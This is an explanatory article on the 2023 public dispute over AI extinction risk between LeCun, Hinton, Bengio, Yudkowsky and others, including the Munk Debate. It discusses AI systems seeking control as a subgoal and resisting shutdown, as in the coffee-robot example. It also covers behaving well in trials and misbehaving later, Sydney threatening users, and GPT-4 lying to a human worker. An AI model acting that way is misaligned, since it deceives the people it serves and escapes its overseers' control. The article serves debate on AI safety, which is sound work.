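# The 2023 Twitter dispute between Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio over AI extinction risk

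## Why Hinton and Bengio began warning of extinction in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are computer scientists who spent decades working on artificial neural networks. These programs consist of many simple connected units and learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections, rather than by following rules a programmer wrote. For much of that time, most of their field thought the approach hopeless. Faster chips and larger datasets made it work, and it became known as deep learning. The three men shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their part in it. In 2023, Hinton and Bengio warned publicly that the technology could wipe out humanity, while LeCun argued almost daily on Twitter (renamed X that July) that it would not.

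LeCun, Hinton and Bengio were arguing about existential risk (x-risk), the risk that something kills all humans or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

### The people and the place

Hinton, who turned 75 in the months before the dispute, is a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. In the 1980s he helped to popularise backpropagation, the procedure that traces a neural network's error back through its layers and works out how to change each connection to reduce it. In 2012 he and two students built a network that could identify objects in pictures. Google bought the resulting company for $44 million (Confino, 2024, *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*), and Hinton worked there for ten years. Bengio teaches at the University of Montreal and founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute. His work on "attention" contributed to the design of today's large language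 models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. LeCun, once a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton, developed the networks that first read handwriting and images well, and in 2023 he was chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook. Bengio was the only one of the three who had never taken a job with a tech giant (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*), which came to matter once people began to question each other's motives.

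Four other people come up repeatedly in this account. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and had argued for about two decades that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubted the extinction threat and argued alongside LeCun in the Munk Debate in June 2023. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, had said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

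LeCun, Hinton and Bengio argued on Twitter largely because machine-learning researchers had for years announced papers there and critiqued them within hours, long before any journal could. A laureate, a lab executive and a self-taught writer like Yudkowsky could reply to one another directly while journalists read along. The format favored short, confident posts. Bengio, who preferred long essays on his own website, called social media "terribly polarizing" in August 2023.

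### March to May 2023

- **29 March.** Bengio signed "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter that Tegmark's institute had organised. It called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.
- **1 May.** The *New York Times* reported that Hinton had left Google. He gave his age as part of the reason and a change of mind about digital intelligence as the rest.
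- **30 May.** The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It put reducing the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton and Bengio signed. LeCun did not.

The pause letter called for a specific measure and covered many harms, so a person could sign it out of worry about disinformation alone. The May statement named extinction but proposed no measures. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed the statement, and Goudarzi (2023), reporting on it for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked why people with such grave fears kept releasing and improving the technology.

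### LeCun's reading of his colleagues

In April, between the letter and Hinton's departure, LeCun wrote in a Facebook discussion with Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, that as far as he could tell, neither Bengio nor Hinton believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson objected. Bengio had signed the pause letter and had written that nobody could be certain such AI tools would not prove catastrophic to society, and Hinton had said in a widely shared video that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. LeCun replied that the worry, apparently meaning Bengio's, was about political, economic and environmental disruption. He doubted that it extended to an uncontrollable "hard takeoff", a jump from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI in a very short time.

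This was a defensible reading of Bengio in April. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, the post explaining his signature, Bengio wrote that it would be "technically wrong" to say GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He said the likely danger was what people with bad intentions, or no idea of the consequences, would do with such tools. He also distanced himself from "long-termism", the view that effects on the far future should dominate our priorities, and said that harm to people alive today was much more tangible.

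Both men's statements in May contradicted this reading. On 3 May Hinton told a conference at MIT that humanity's survival was at stake, and Bengio told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, though more optimistic by temperament. Three days later, in an interview in The Spectator Australia's *‘We may be history’* (2023), Hinton compared the new systems to aliens whom people had failed to notice "because they speak very good English". Later that month Bengio published an essay on how AI might endanger the species, and then both men signed the extinction statement. When asked in later years to estimate the risk, Hinton said his own instinct was 50 per cent, which he lowered to between 10 and 20 per cent out of respect for more hopeful colleagues. Bengio also cast doubt on the guess about hard takeoff when he wrote in June that the scenario that concerned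 him most was an algorithmic improvement that, once scaled up, produced a major jump in intelligence.

### Hinton's argument

Hinton's case has three steps, and it needs all of them.

Hinton's first argument compares brains with digital hardware. A person's knowledge depends on the peculiarities of their own brain and is lost when they die. They can pass it on only by getting others to imitate them, which is slow. A digital network's knowledge is stored as numbers, the connection strengths or "weights", so any suitable computer can run an exact copy. Thousands of copies can therefore learn from different data at once and average the changes to their weights, so that each gains what all the others learned. Hinton made this argument in his abstract for a Cambridge lecture on 25 May, reproduced in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). He told the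 BBC, as Fortune (2023) reported, that it was as if there were 10,000 people and whenever one learned something, "everybody automatically knew it".

Hinton also said that in his last years at Google he had looked for a learning procedure that could run on low-power, brain-like hardware. The ones he found worked on small networks, but backpropagation on digital machines always scaled better. He began to suspect that this was because digital learning was simply superior, not because of any failing of his. He estimated that GPT-4 had about one per cent as many connections as a human brain but knew thousands of times more facts than any one person. Digital learning does use far more energy, since a training cluster draws as much power as a small town and a brain only as much as a dim light bulb.

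All this concerns how fast a machine can acquire knowledge. It does not show that the machine can reason or plan, a point LeCun stressed.

The second step in Hinton's argument is that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. He could think of one good exception, a baby controlling its mother, and evolution had to build the mother's responses to make that possible. The evidence for this generalisation is thin, because it comes from creatures that evolved in competition with each other, and nobody had yet tested it on machines that people design.

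The third step explains why an AI system might seek control even without malice. AI systems are more useful if they can set intermediate goals. A program asked to arrange a holiday, for example, has to work out for itself that it needs a flight and a hotel. Researchers call a goal pursued as a means to another an instrumental goal (Hinton says "subgoal"), and control is an instrumental goal that helps with almost anything. "If these things get carried away with getting more control, we're in trouble," Hinton said at the MIT event, which Brown describes in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Such a system would not need a body, because it would have read Machiavelli and every novel and could talk people into acting for it. Hinton told Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, that the open research question was how to prevent AI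 systems from ever wanting control, and that nobody knew the answer. That question is part of the problem of alignment, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend.

### Bengio's argument

Bengio set out his case almost as a proof in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published in May. He defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans, possibly endangering the species. He starts from two hypotheses. The first is that brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence in a machine is possible. The second, which is also Hinton's first step, is that a computer that could learn as well as a human would generally surpass humans, because it can copy itself and pool experience. Since researchers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, he concludes that somebody could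 build a superhuman AI with goals of its own. Such a system is potentially rogue unless its goals guarantee human well-being, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.

The argument throughout is that AI could cause harm. Bengio himself raises the objection that this does not mean it will, and he answers by describing how the harm might come about.

The quickest route to a rogue AI is for someone to create one deliberately. Once the method is public, one genocidal person with the means is enough. This might require only a download and a sentence of instructions, whereas a nuclear bomb takes enormous capital and expertise and destroys one city. Bengio had little faith in built-in restraints because users had found ways to get around ChatGPT's rules within a few months of its release.

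The other route is accident. Telling a machine what one wants is like writing a contract, and no contract covers every case. Bengio's usual example is the corporation. Society tells it to maximise profit within the law, and it finds loopholes or lobbies to change the law. An AI told to fix climate change might design a virus that decimates the human population if its instructions were unclear about what counts as harm. An AI might also find a way to tamper with its own reward signal ("wireheading"), and maintaining that reward could then override its other goals. Competition makes such accidents more likely, since armies and companies gain by giving their systems more autonomy.

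In June came *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, in which Bengio answers 22 questions and objections from an imagined sceptic. It opens with a poll. Readers are to put a probability on four statements, assuming that regulation does not change:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately direct one towards a catastrophic end.
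- C: given A, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: given A and either B or C, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The bracketed term gives the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. Someone who puts all four probabilities at one half gets 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 19 per cent. Bengio gives no figures of his own in the formula. "Catastrophe" here also includes the ruin of democracy and human rights, so the result is not a probability of extinction.

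Bengio uses the poll to support an argument about caution. A sceptic in the FAQ says that scenarios this uncertain should count for next to nothing. Bengio replies that "uncertain" does not mean "unlikely", and that when a danger is plausible but its details are unclear, the sensible response is to study it and prepare. In an August essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he used an example from 1939. The physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 per cent and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility. Leo Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume it would happen and take precautions. Bengio argued that Fermi's kind of caution is appropriate for making scientific claims, but that decisions call for Szilard's.

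This argument from high stakes works only if the probability of extinction is more than negligible, because otherwise it would justify alarm about nearly anything. To show that the probability was high enough, Bengio pointed to the speed of recent progress and the agreement of many experts. Those experts were not wholly independent of one another, since Hinton had commented on a draft of the May essay and Bengio cited Hinton's lecture as a source on the advantages of digital machines.

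### What changed, and what neither man claimed

Hinton and Bengio changed their minds mainly about how soon AI would surpass people. Hinton had thought this was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, but he no longer did. He also gave up a belief he had held for most of his career, that neural networks would improve as they became more like brains. Bengio cut his forecast for superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. In June he was 95 per cent confident in that range, and in August he was 90 per cent confident in it for human-level AI. He had read the case for existential risk in 2019, in a draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, and accepted it intellectually without letting it affect his work. When ChatGPT appeared, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was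 more struck by how rarely it failed.

LeCun had also changed his mind about how soon human-level AI might arrive, if Bengio's account is right. In his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) to a US Senate subcommittee in July, Bengio said that all three laureates now thought it plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. He also said that Hinton believed the necessary ingredients were probably already known, while he and LeCun thought something was still missing in reasoning. Bengio therefore shared one of LeCun's main technical doubts about LLMs, but he was still frightened because he thought the missing piece might be found soon.

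Neither Hinton nor Bengio said that extinction was certain or that the models of 2023 could cause it. "Nobody really knows what's going to happen," Hinton said in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*. Bengio wrote in May that AI systems dangerous enough to escape human control did not yet exist, and he warned that simply saying "We're doomed" would not help. Several AI ethics researchers charged that spring that concern about extinction was drawing attention away from present harms such as discrimination. Bengio said it should not, and argued that both problems called for the same audits and oversight.

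Bengio and Hinton differed on what to do. Bengio wanted the pause, and in his May essay he also suggested a ban on giving autonomy to systems beyond GPT-4's abilities. Hinton had not signed the letter. He told the *New York Times* that researchers should not scale the technology up until they knew whether they could control it, yet within days he was calling a pause "utterly unrealistic", as Daniel (2023) reports in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*. These remarks are consistent if he meant that stopping would be wise but would not happen, since he said that China would not stop if the United States did. On 5 May he tweeted that development should continue, with "comparable resources" going into safety.

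By September 2026, Hinton had joined calls to slow AI down (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). He was still warning that a system might derive subgoals that led it to get rid of people. Bengio said that month that humanity was "losing control" of the technology, and in October he urged researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies, in an open letter in the newsletter *Transformer* (Bengio, 2026).

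## LeCun's arguments on Twitter and the exchange with Yudkowsky

LeCun made most of his case in short posts, many of them replies. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a conversation from April 2023, he told Andrew Ng there was "no question in my mind" that machines would overtake people in the next few decades. He did not call himself unconcerned, but in a tweet that Joerg Weiss copied onto the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that almost everyone considered making superhuman AI safe "eminently doable", and that almost no one believed an imperfect job would doom humanity. He gave five reasons for this confidence, several of which depend on the others.

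### Airliner safety in 1890

LeCun thought the discussion had started too early. He wrote that much of it was "as speculative as discussions about airliner safety in 1890". He argued that there is nothing to make safe until somebody has a basic design that could credibly reach human-level intelligence, and asked Ng how anyone could design seat belts for a car that did not exist. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* (Leong, 2023) reproduces another post in which LeCun said that without a semi-credible design "we are discussing the sex of angels".

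This argument is sensible, because safety engineers work on particulars. They learned what repeated pressurisation does to an aircraft cabin from the Comet airliners that broke up in 1954, and they could not have worked it out by thought alone in 1890.

But the comparison assumes a long gap, like the decades aviation had, between the first working machine and the time when a great deal depends on it. If alignment needs twenty years of research and the gap is two years, people who wait for a design before starting that research will start too late. In 2023 nobody knew how long either would be. The comparison also assumes that the early failures are survivable, which is the point in dispute.

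LeCun did not entirely follow his own advice either. In 2022 he published a sketch of a human-level system, and in both the paper and his talks about it, he described the design as controllable. By the summer of 2023 his slides included a passage on how to solve the alignment problem, which Leong considered a small victory for the people who had been asking LeCun to think about it.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

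LeCun wrote in one of his longer posts that "equating intelligence with dominance is the main fallacy" of the debate. He argued that some humans want to dominate because we evolved as a hierarchical social species, and that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have the same drive. Orangutans are also clever, but they live mostly alone and lack it. Even among humans, the cleverest people are seldom the ones in charge or the ones who most want to be. Politicians and executives employ staff who are smarter than they are, and most of those staff have no wish to take over. LeCun expected AI to be like them. He had made the argument about animals in 2019, in a *Scientific American* article with the neuroscientist Tony Zador called "Don't Fear the Terminator".

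This argument answers the Hollywood version of the worry well, because a machine that wasn't bred to compete for status has no obvious reason to seek it.

The more serious version of the worry is about instrumental goals rather than craving, a point Hinton also relied on. Whatever a system is trying to do, it will usually do it better with more resources and without being switched off. Stuart Russell, whose book Bengio had read in draft, put this to LeCun in a Facebook debate in 2019. His example was a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot can stop that person, then doing so is part of the best plan for fetching coffee, even if the robot has no survival instinct or hatred. Orangutans are not evidence against this argument, because they show only that a clever animal can lack a drive to dominate.

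LeCun understood the reply and answered it with an argument about engineering. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of Yudkowsky's institute, quotes an earlier statement in which LeCun said that disaster would take "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes". He compared it to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off. In his view, a competent designer of the coffee robot would add a term to its objective that forbids hurting people. That may be right, but the argument now depends on whether designers know how to write that term, rather than on the nature of intelligence.

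The employee example has a similar weakness. Employees have human scruples and are watched by colleagues of about their own ability. Even so, a fair number of dictators started out as useful subordinates.

### Objective-driven AI

LeCun argued that people would write that term, since they were building the systems. He wrote that AI systems would want to take over only if somebody had "specifically designed" them that way, and that people would obviously do the opposite. He told Ng it was very improbable that people would be smart enough to build superintelligent machines but "not smart enough to design good objectives".

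Unlike many optimists he had a design in mind. He agreed with his critics that auto-regressive LLMs, which produce an answer one token after another, cannot be reliably controlled, though he also thought them too weak to be dangerous. He proposed to replace them with what he called objective-driven AI, which would work roughly as follows:

1. A *world model* predicts what state the world will be in after each of a series of possible actions. LeCun wanted to train it with a method called a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and leaves out the unpredictable detail.
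2. A *cost module* gives each predicted state a number. Low is good.
3. A *planner* searches for the actions with the lowest total cost, C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where s₁ to s_T are the predicted states. Only then does the system act.

The cost of a state has two parts. The "intrinsic cost" is fixed by the designers and acts like pain or hunger in an animal. A "critic" learns from experience to estimate future intrinsic cost. Safety rules are added as extra costs, so a plan that breaks one scores badly and the planner looks for another.

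LeCun's system is attractive because it would check every plan against rules. Safety training makes an LLM less likely to give a harmful answer, but nothing in the LLM checks the answer against a rule before the LLM outputs it. LeCun's system also has separate parts, so engineers could test and debug them one by one, much as they do with a self-driving car.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety and brain algorithms, gave the most detailed reply. He thought LeCun's design might well lead to kind and controllable AI, but only if somebody first solved a hard technical problem. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) locates that problem in the intrinsic cost. Designers can write a formula for a low battery, but nobody knows how to write one for "the people nearby are flourishing", especially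 when the formula's inputs come from a world model whose internal representations the machine has learned for itself.

The critic does not make the design safe, because it learns from the past. If pleasing people always went with low cost in training, the critic will score pleasing people as good, and the machine will seem friendly. Once the machine can invent new technology, it can reach situations unlike anything in its training, and in some of those the critic's estimate will be badly wrong. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, quotes his argument that the machine's brainstorming is then "actively seeking out such anomalies", because an error in the critic looks to the planner like a brilliant solution. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for sugar as a guide to calories, and people invented artificial sweeteners that satisfy the taste without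 the calories.

Adding a rule to fix the problem is less reassuring than it sounds, because a better planner searches more and finds more of the loopholes. The reply to Byrnes suggests changes to the architecture that might deal with his objection. It also remarks that human AI developers already fall for clever plans this way, so the problem is unsolved in people too.

In a later post, *Munk AI debate* (2023), Byrnes said this was probably the biggest reason he and LeCun disagreed. LeCun thinks he knows in outline how to build an obedient human-level AI, but Byrnes thinks the same plans would produce one that pursued its own interests "with callous disregard for humanity". If LeCun came to agree, Byrnes expected him to drop many of his other arguments too, including the hope that good AI will stop bad AI.

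Nobody has built objective-driven AI near human level, so the evidence on whether developers can make a system obedient comes from LLMs. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. In long conversations the chatbot called itself Sydney, threatened some users and told a *New York Times* reporter to leave his wife. Within days Microsoft limited the length of conversations. Developers were also making progress through training. In their conversation about the pause, Ng told LeCun that models trained to follow instructions were much less toxic than earlier ones such as GPT-3, though they still made things up.

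That progress supports LeCun's view that people can correct bad behaviour when they find it. But Sydney is evidence against his account of how such behaviour arises, because the chatbot threatened people even though nobody at Microsoft had "specifically designed" it to. Such rudeness is still a long way from trying to take over. The corrections were also shallow, since users could often undo them by asking a model to play a villain or write a story.

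### Turbojets and the off switch

LeCun argued that AI's designers would make mistakes and then fix them, as engineers always do. Making AI safe would be "a process of iterative refinement", as it had been for cars and aeroplanes. The first cars had poor brakes and no seat belts, and there were no traffic signals. He said slight errors might hurt some people but would not wipe out humanity. Developers would build a prototype, try it on a small scale, fix what went wrong and only then deploy it widely, at which point governments would set standards. He told Ng that AI was not qualitatively different from earlier technology in this respect.

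If the repairs fail, "you just don't build it," LeCun said at a press event in Paris in June. He called the idea that AI poses a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, also records his remark that the machine would still be running in a data centre "with an off switch". On Twitter he wrote that, at worst, nobody would find a good way to make such systems safe "and we won't deploy them".

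Supporters of the pause letter often cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a model. Biologists there had agreed to contain some experiments on recombinant DNA. Ng approved of Asilomar but thought it a poor comparison. He argued that even the most powerful government cannot control a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory, whereas a government can order a company to shut down its servers.

LeCun probably meant that developers will see trouble coming and stop, although his tweet, taken literally, puts the risk at zero, since the worst case is a cancelled product. He did not dwell on what stopping would require. Somebody has to measure the danger, and somebody has to have the authority and the nerve to halt a profitable project. The disagreement is therefore about how much warning developers will get and whether they will act on it. People on the other side expect little warning, partly because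 a system capable of planning, unlike a turbojet on a test stand, would have reason to behave well during a small-scale trial and misbehave later.

In November 2022, a couple of weeks before ChatGPT appeared, LeCun's employer, Meta, released Galactica, an LLM for scientists. Critics said the false but fluent text it produced would seriously damage scientific publishing, and Meta took it down after three days.

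LeCun could have cited Galactica's withdrawal as an example of his own scenario, in which a company tries something, hears that it is faulty and withdraws it without being legally required to. But a year later he wrote that Galactica had been "murdered by a ravenous Twitter mob". He thought the danger was imaginary, and he may have been right, since ChatGPT also made things up and stayed online. But "you just don't build it" depends on the people in charge agreeing on when a system is unsafe, and LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed with Galactica's critics.

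LeCun's faith in small trials also shaped his view of regulation. He wanted governments to regulate products but leave research and development alone, and he told Ng that delaying research smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism". His sequence of prototype, small trial and wide release places the danger at release, but a system able to escape human control might do so earlier, while its makers were still testing it.

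### The hard takeoff

LeCun's argument also depended on the last step to superhuman ability being slow, because iteration takes time. He called the hard takeoff scenario "utterly impossible" and people who believed in it "Yuddites", after Yudkowsky and the Luddites.

LeCun's argument rested partly on his view that all intelligence, including human intelligence, is specialised. He thought that being clever in one domain makes a creature strong in some settings and weak in others. A virus can kill a person even though it has no intelligence. If there is no single general ability, no single discovery can multiply it overnight. He also expected intermediate stages. In the *Lex Fridman Podcast*'s "Transcript for Yann Lecun", from March 2024, he says that superintelligence will not arrive as an event, because machines as capable as a cat will come first and people will learn to control those.

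Many people, including some who worry about extinction, found Yudkowsky's fastest scenario, a takeoff within days or less, far-fetched. But "utterly impossible" is a strong phrase for a process nobody has observed, and a takeoff could still happen over months even if it could not happen in days. One reader of LeCun's posts, who was half inclined to agree with him about Yudkowsky's version, still put the chance of a takeoff lasting months at more than 10 per cent. A few months would be very little time for the cycle of trial and repair that produced safe jet engines. Specialisation also helps less than it seems to, because LeCun himself expected machines to surpass people "in all the domains where humans are intelligent", which, as Leong pointed out, is what most people mean by artificial general intelligence.

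### The exchange of April 2023

LeCun and Yudkowsky argued most of this out on Twitter in late April, a month after the pause letter.

LeCun began by arguing that a system built to his design, which optimises its objectives while running, would satisfy them, and that giving it objectives that match human values is easier than Yudkowsky claimed. Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted the first point, since any sufficiently intelligent system will be good at pursuing whatever objectives it has. He saw the whole problem as giving the system objectives that match human values.

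LeCun then made his best-known analogy, comparing the control of superhuman AI to corporate law. He argued that humanity has been setting objectives for superhuman entities ever since people began to form groups and make laws. In his analogy, a company is such an entity because it can do things no individual can, and the law more or less controls its behavior.

Yudkowsky listed three conditions that AI systems would have to meet for this to apply to them. They would have to be about as friendly to humans as the humans who make up companies are, be no better than companies at colluding with each other, and never go beyond the level of a company.

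Yudkowsky put most weight on the last of these, because he thought companies were not very superhuman. He wrote that all of Meta's employees with spears could overrun one defender with a spear, but that thinking does not add up in the same way. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves over the internet with advice from four strong young players. Yudkowsky concluded that "humans really scale very poorly", and he doubted that the whole staff of Meta exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann "for brilliance in every dimension".

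The chess example understates a little what groups can do. A chess team makes one move at a time however many people are on it, whereas a car company can have ten thousand people doing different things at once. But Yudkowsky's point seems right for coming up with a single brilliant idea or finding a loophole in a statute. The history of companies also gives LeCun's argument little support. The East India Company conquered a good part of India, and much of corporate law grew out of failures to keep companies under control.

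LeCun replied that he was not staking anybody's life on anything, and that it was plain wrong to think a slight error in alignment would lead to extinction. He did not address the three conditions or the point about scaling. Yudkowsky asked him to state openly the premise that AI would be no more capable than a corporation, given how much depended on it. LeCun then changed the subject to Yudkowsky's warnings, which he called scaremongering that was already harming people. He said a high-school student had written to him after falling into a deep depression over predictions of an AI apocalypse.

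Yudkowsky retorted that LeCun was "a lead employee at... Facebook" and had himself contributed to plenty of teenage depression. He conceded in the same post that LeCun's conduct could not justify his own, then argued that if an asteroid is falling, people should not keep quiet about it just because the news will depress teenagers. LeCun replied that scaring people about an asteroid that does not exist will depress them for nothing.

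Both men were right on that point, but it didn't settle their disagreement, because whether to talk about the asteroid depends on whether there is one. LeCun continued with the theme afterwards. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* reports that he and fellow AI researcher François Chollet warned that such predictions leave people anxious and helpless when they might be looking for solutions. The harm may well be real. Yudkowsky, asked on a podcast for advice to high-school students, had told them not to expect long lives.

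LeCun also brought up credentials, writing that scientists learn "methods and protocols to avoid deluding yourself" by doing a PhD and getting papers through peer review. Yudkowsky has no degree. This gives outsiders some reason to be wary of him, but LeCun could hardly use the same argument against Hinton or Bengio.

LeCun and Yudkowsky engaged with each other over the corporate analogy for about three turns, and Yudkowsky argued that part better. They disagreed about whether people will get a chance to correct their first serious mistake with a superhuman system, which was the question that mattered most to both of them. LeCun thought they would.

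## The Munk Debate of June 2023 and the argument over it online

Two months after his exchange with Yudkowsky, LeCun made much the same case at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates. On 22 June 2023, at a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto, he and Mitchell argued against the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat", while Bengio and Tegmark argued for it (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023).

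Tegmark, LeCun, Bengio and Mitchell gave opening statements in that order, with six minutes each. Three-minute rebuttals followed, then about forty minutes of open discussion moderated by Rudyard Griffiths. The speakers gave their closing statements in reverse order. Griffiths had interviewed all four beforehand for The Hub, the Canadian news site he ran, and the interviews are a better guide to what each of them thought because they could speak without interruption.

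### What the four speakers argued

Tegmark began with the growing power of weapons, from rocks to nuclear bombs. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the recording, he then disagreed with LeCun's tweet about iterative refinement. He argued that trial and error suits weaker technologies but not one as powerful as superhuman AI.

Tegmark had told Griffiths that AI could wipe people out in three ways. A rogue system might pursue a goal that conflicts with ours, as people drove species extinct while clearing rainforest for money. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible might order an obedient system to do it. Or people might be outcompeted, as companies with AI chief executives and armies with AI generals beat those without them, until humans were neither in control nor economically useful. LeCun's promise to build obedient machines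 does not answer this last scenario, because every machine in it could be obeying its owner. However, Tegmark said only that the scenario "could end badly" and did not show that it ends in extinction.

Bengio mostly repeated the case from his spring essays. He told Griffiths that he would worry even if superhuman AI were twenty years away, because the world had spent decades doing little about climate change. On stage he pointed out that LeCun kept proposing solutions to the safety problem, which implied that the problem was real.

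LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem" and returned to his examples of turbojets and orangutans. He also gave a new example of engineers choosing not to build something. In the 1950s people seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets, but gave up on them because they were too dangerous. The example is only partly reassuring, because the governments involved went on building nuclear weapons.

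LeCun responded to the worry about malicious users by saying that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have the more powerful AI. He noted that social networks already relied on AI to take down hate speech and terrorist propaganda. But nobody controls where a new virus spreads in the way that a social network controls the place where propaganda appears.

Mitchell had debated a similar motion against Stuart Russell on the Munk podcast two years earlier, as CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) notes. She argued that fear of extinction rested on speculation rather than evidence. She told Griffiths that today's systems "have no desires" but that people find it hard not to see a mind in anything that talks. Her example was the widely repeated story that GPT-4 had hired a human worker online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots, and had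 lied to the worker about why. Mitchell had looked into it and found that a human tester had suggested the hiring site and done all the typing. She was right about the hiring, but according to OpenAI's account of the test, the model did come up with the lie, a claim to be visually impaired.

On stage, she addressed the extinction scenarios one at a time. She called it a fallacy to imagine a machine smarter than people in every respect but so lacking in common sense that it fixes climate change by killing everyone. She said terrorists could already find instructions for weapons online, and that the many layers of a complex society would stand in their way. She also said researchers had wrongly predicted superintelligent machines in the 1950s and 1960s, and that talk of extinction drew attention away from disinformation, bias and lost jobs. In the interview, she had added that it was "great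 marketing" for a company to say its product could destroy humanity.

Mitchell's argument about common sense works against a machine that misunderstands its instructions, but not against one that understands them and pursues something else. Bengio made this reply two days after the debate, writing in the FAQ whose poll appears earlier that a system may know what we want without doing it. In *Munk AI debate*, Byrnes compared such a system to a clever sociopath who knows perfectly well that murder is wrong but isn't motivated by that knowledge.

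### The disagreement on the sceptics' side

LeCun and Mitchell voted the same way for conflicting reasons. According to Byrnes, LeCun thought human-level AI was possible within five to twenty years. LeCun expected a design like his own to keep it under control. Mitchell thought AI that could threaten humanity would not arrive in the foreseeable future, though she did not say how many years that covered. She also expected both LeCun's research programme and LLMs to fail.

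The open discussion included the image of a boat heading towards a possible waterfall. Bengio warned about the waterfall, and Mitchell doubted it existed. LeCun argued, in effect, that the crew would work out what to do as they got closer.

LeCun and Mitchell could each vote no without contradicting themselves. But someone who agreed with LeCun about the timing and with Mitchell about the prospects of LeCun's design would be close to Bengio's position, expecting powerful machines soon with no proven way to control them.

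They also differed on how to talk about probability. LeCun compared the risk from AI to that of an asteroid wiping us out, which Tegmark put at about one in 100 million. Mitchell declined to put a number on the AI risk but granted that it was not zero. *Munk Debate on AI*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Tegmark as saying that his side was only arguing that the risk was "not zero percent". That is a very low bar for an existential threat, and by that standard Mitchell had already conceded the motion.

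### The vote

Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience voted for the motion and 33 per cent against. Ninety-two per cent said they might change their minds, which Griffiths thought might be a record for the series.

The voting system failed at the end of the debate, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands. He saw no clear majority, provisionally called it a draw and promised ticket-holders an email ballot within 24 hours. An early figure from the second vote was 61 to 39, and the final count was 64 to 36. Munk Debates awards victory to the side that gains votes, so its *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists the result as "Swing: -3% (Con team win)".

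This is very weak evidence that LeCun and Mitchell persuaded anyone. The organisers did not say how many people answered the email, and those who did may have differed from those who voted in the hall. Even if a thousand people picked at random had voted each time, chance alone could have moved the result by about four points in either direction. The count also changed by three points between the early figure and the final one, as much as the supposed shift in the audience's opinion. Still, most of those who answered thought AI an existential threat even after hearing two well-known scientists say it was not.

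### The argument online

*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) was the first long post-mortem on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. Karl von Wendt, a German writer who tries to explain AI risk to the public, admitted he was heavily biased. He had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily and was dismayed by the early figure. He thought Mitchell's flat dismissal might have made LeCun look like the moderate on stage, and suggested that Bengio next appear with somebody more extreme, such as Yudkowsky. The theory is highly speculative, as he acknowledged, particularly because the audience's vote shifted so little.

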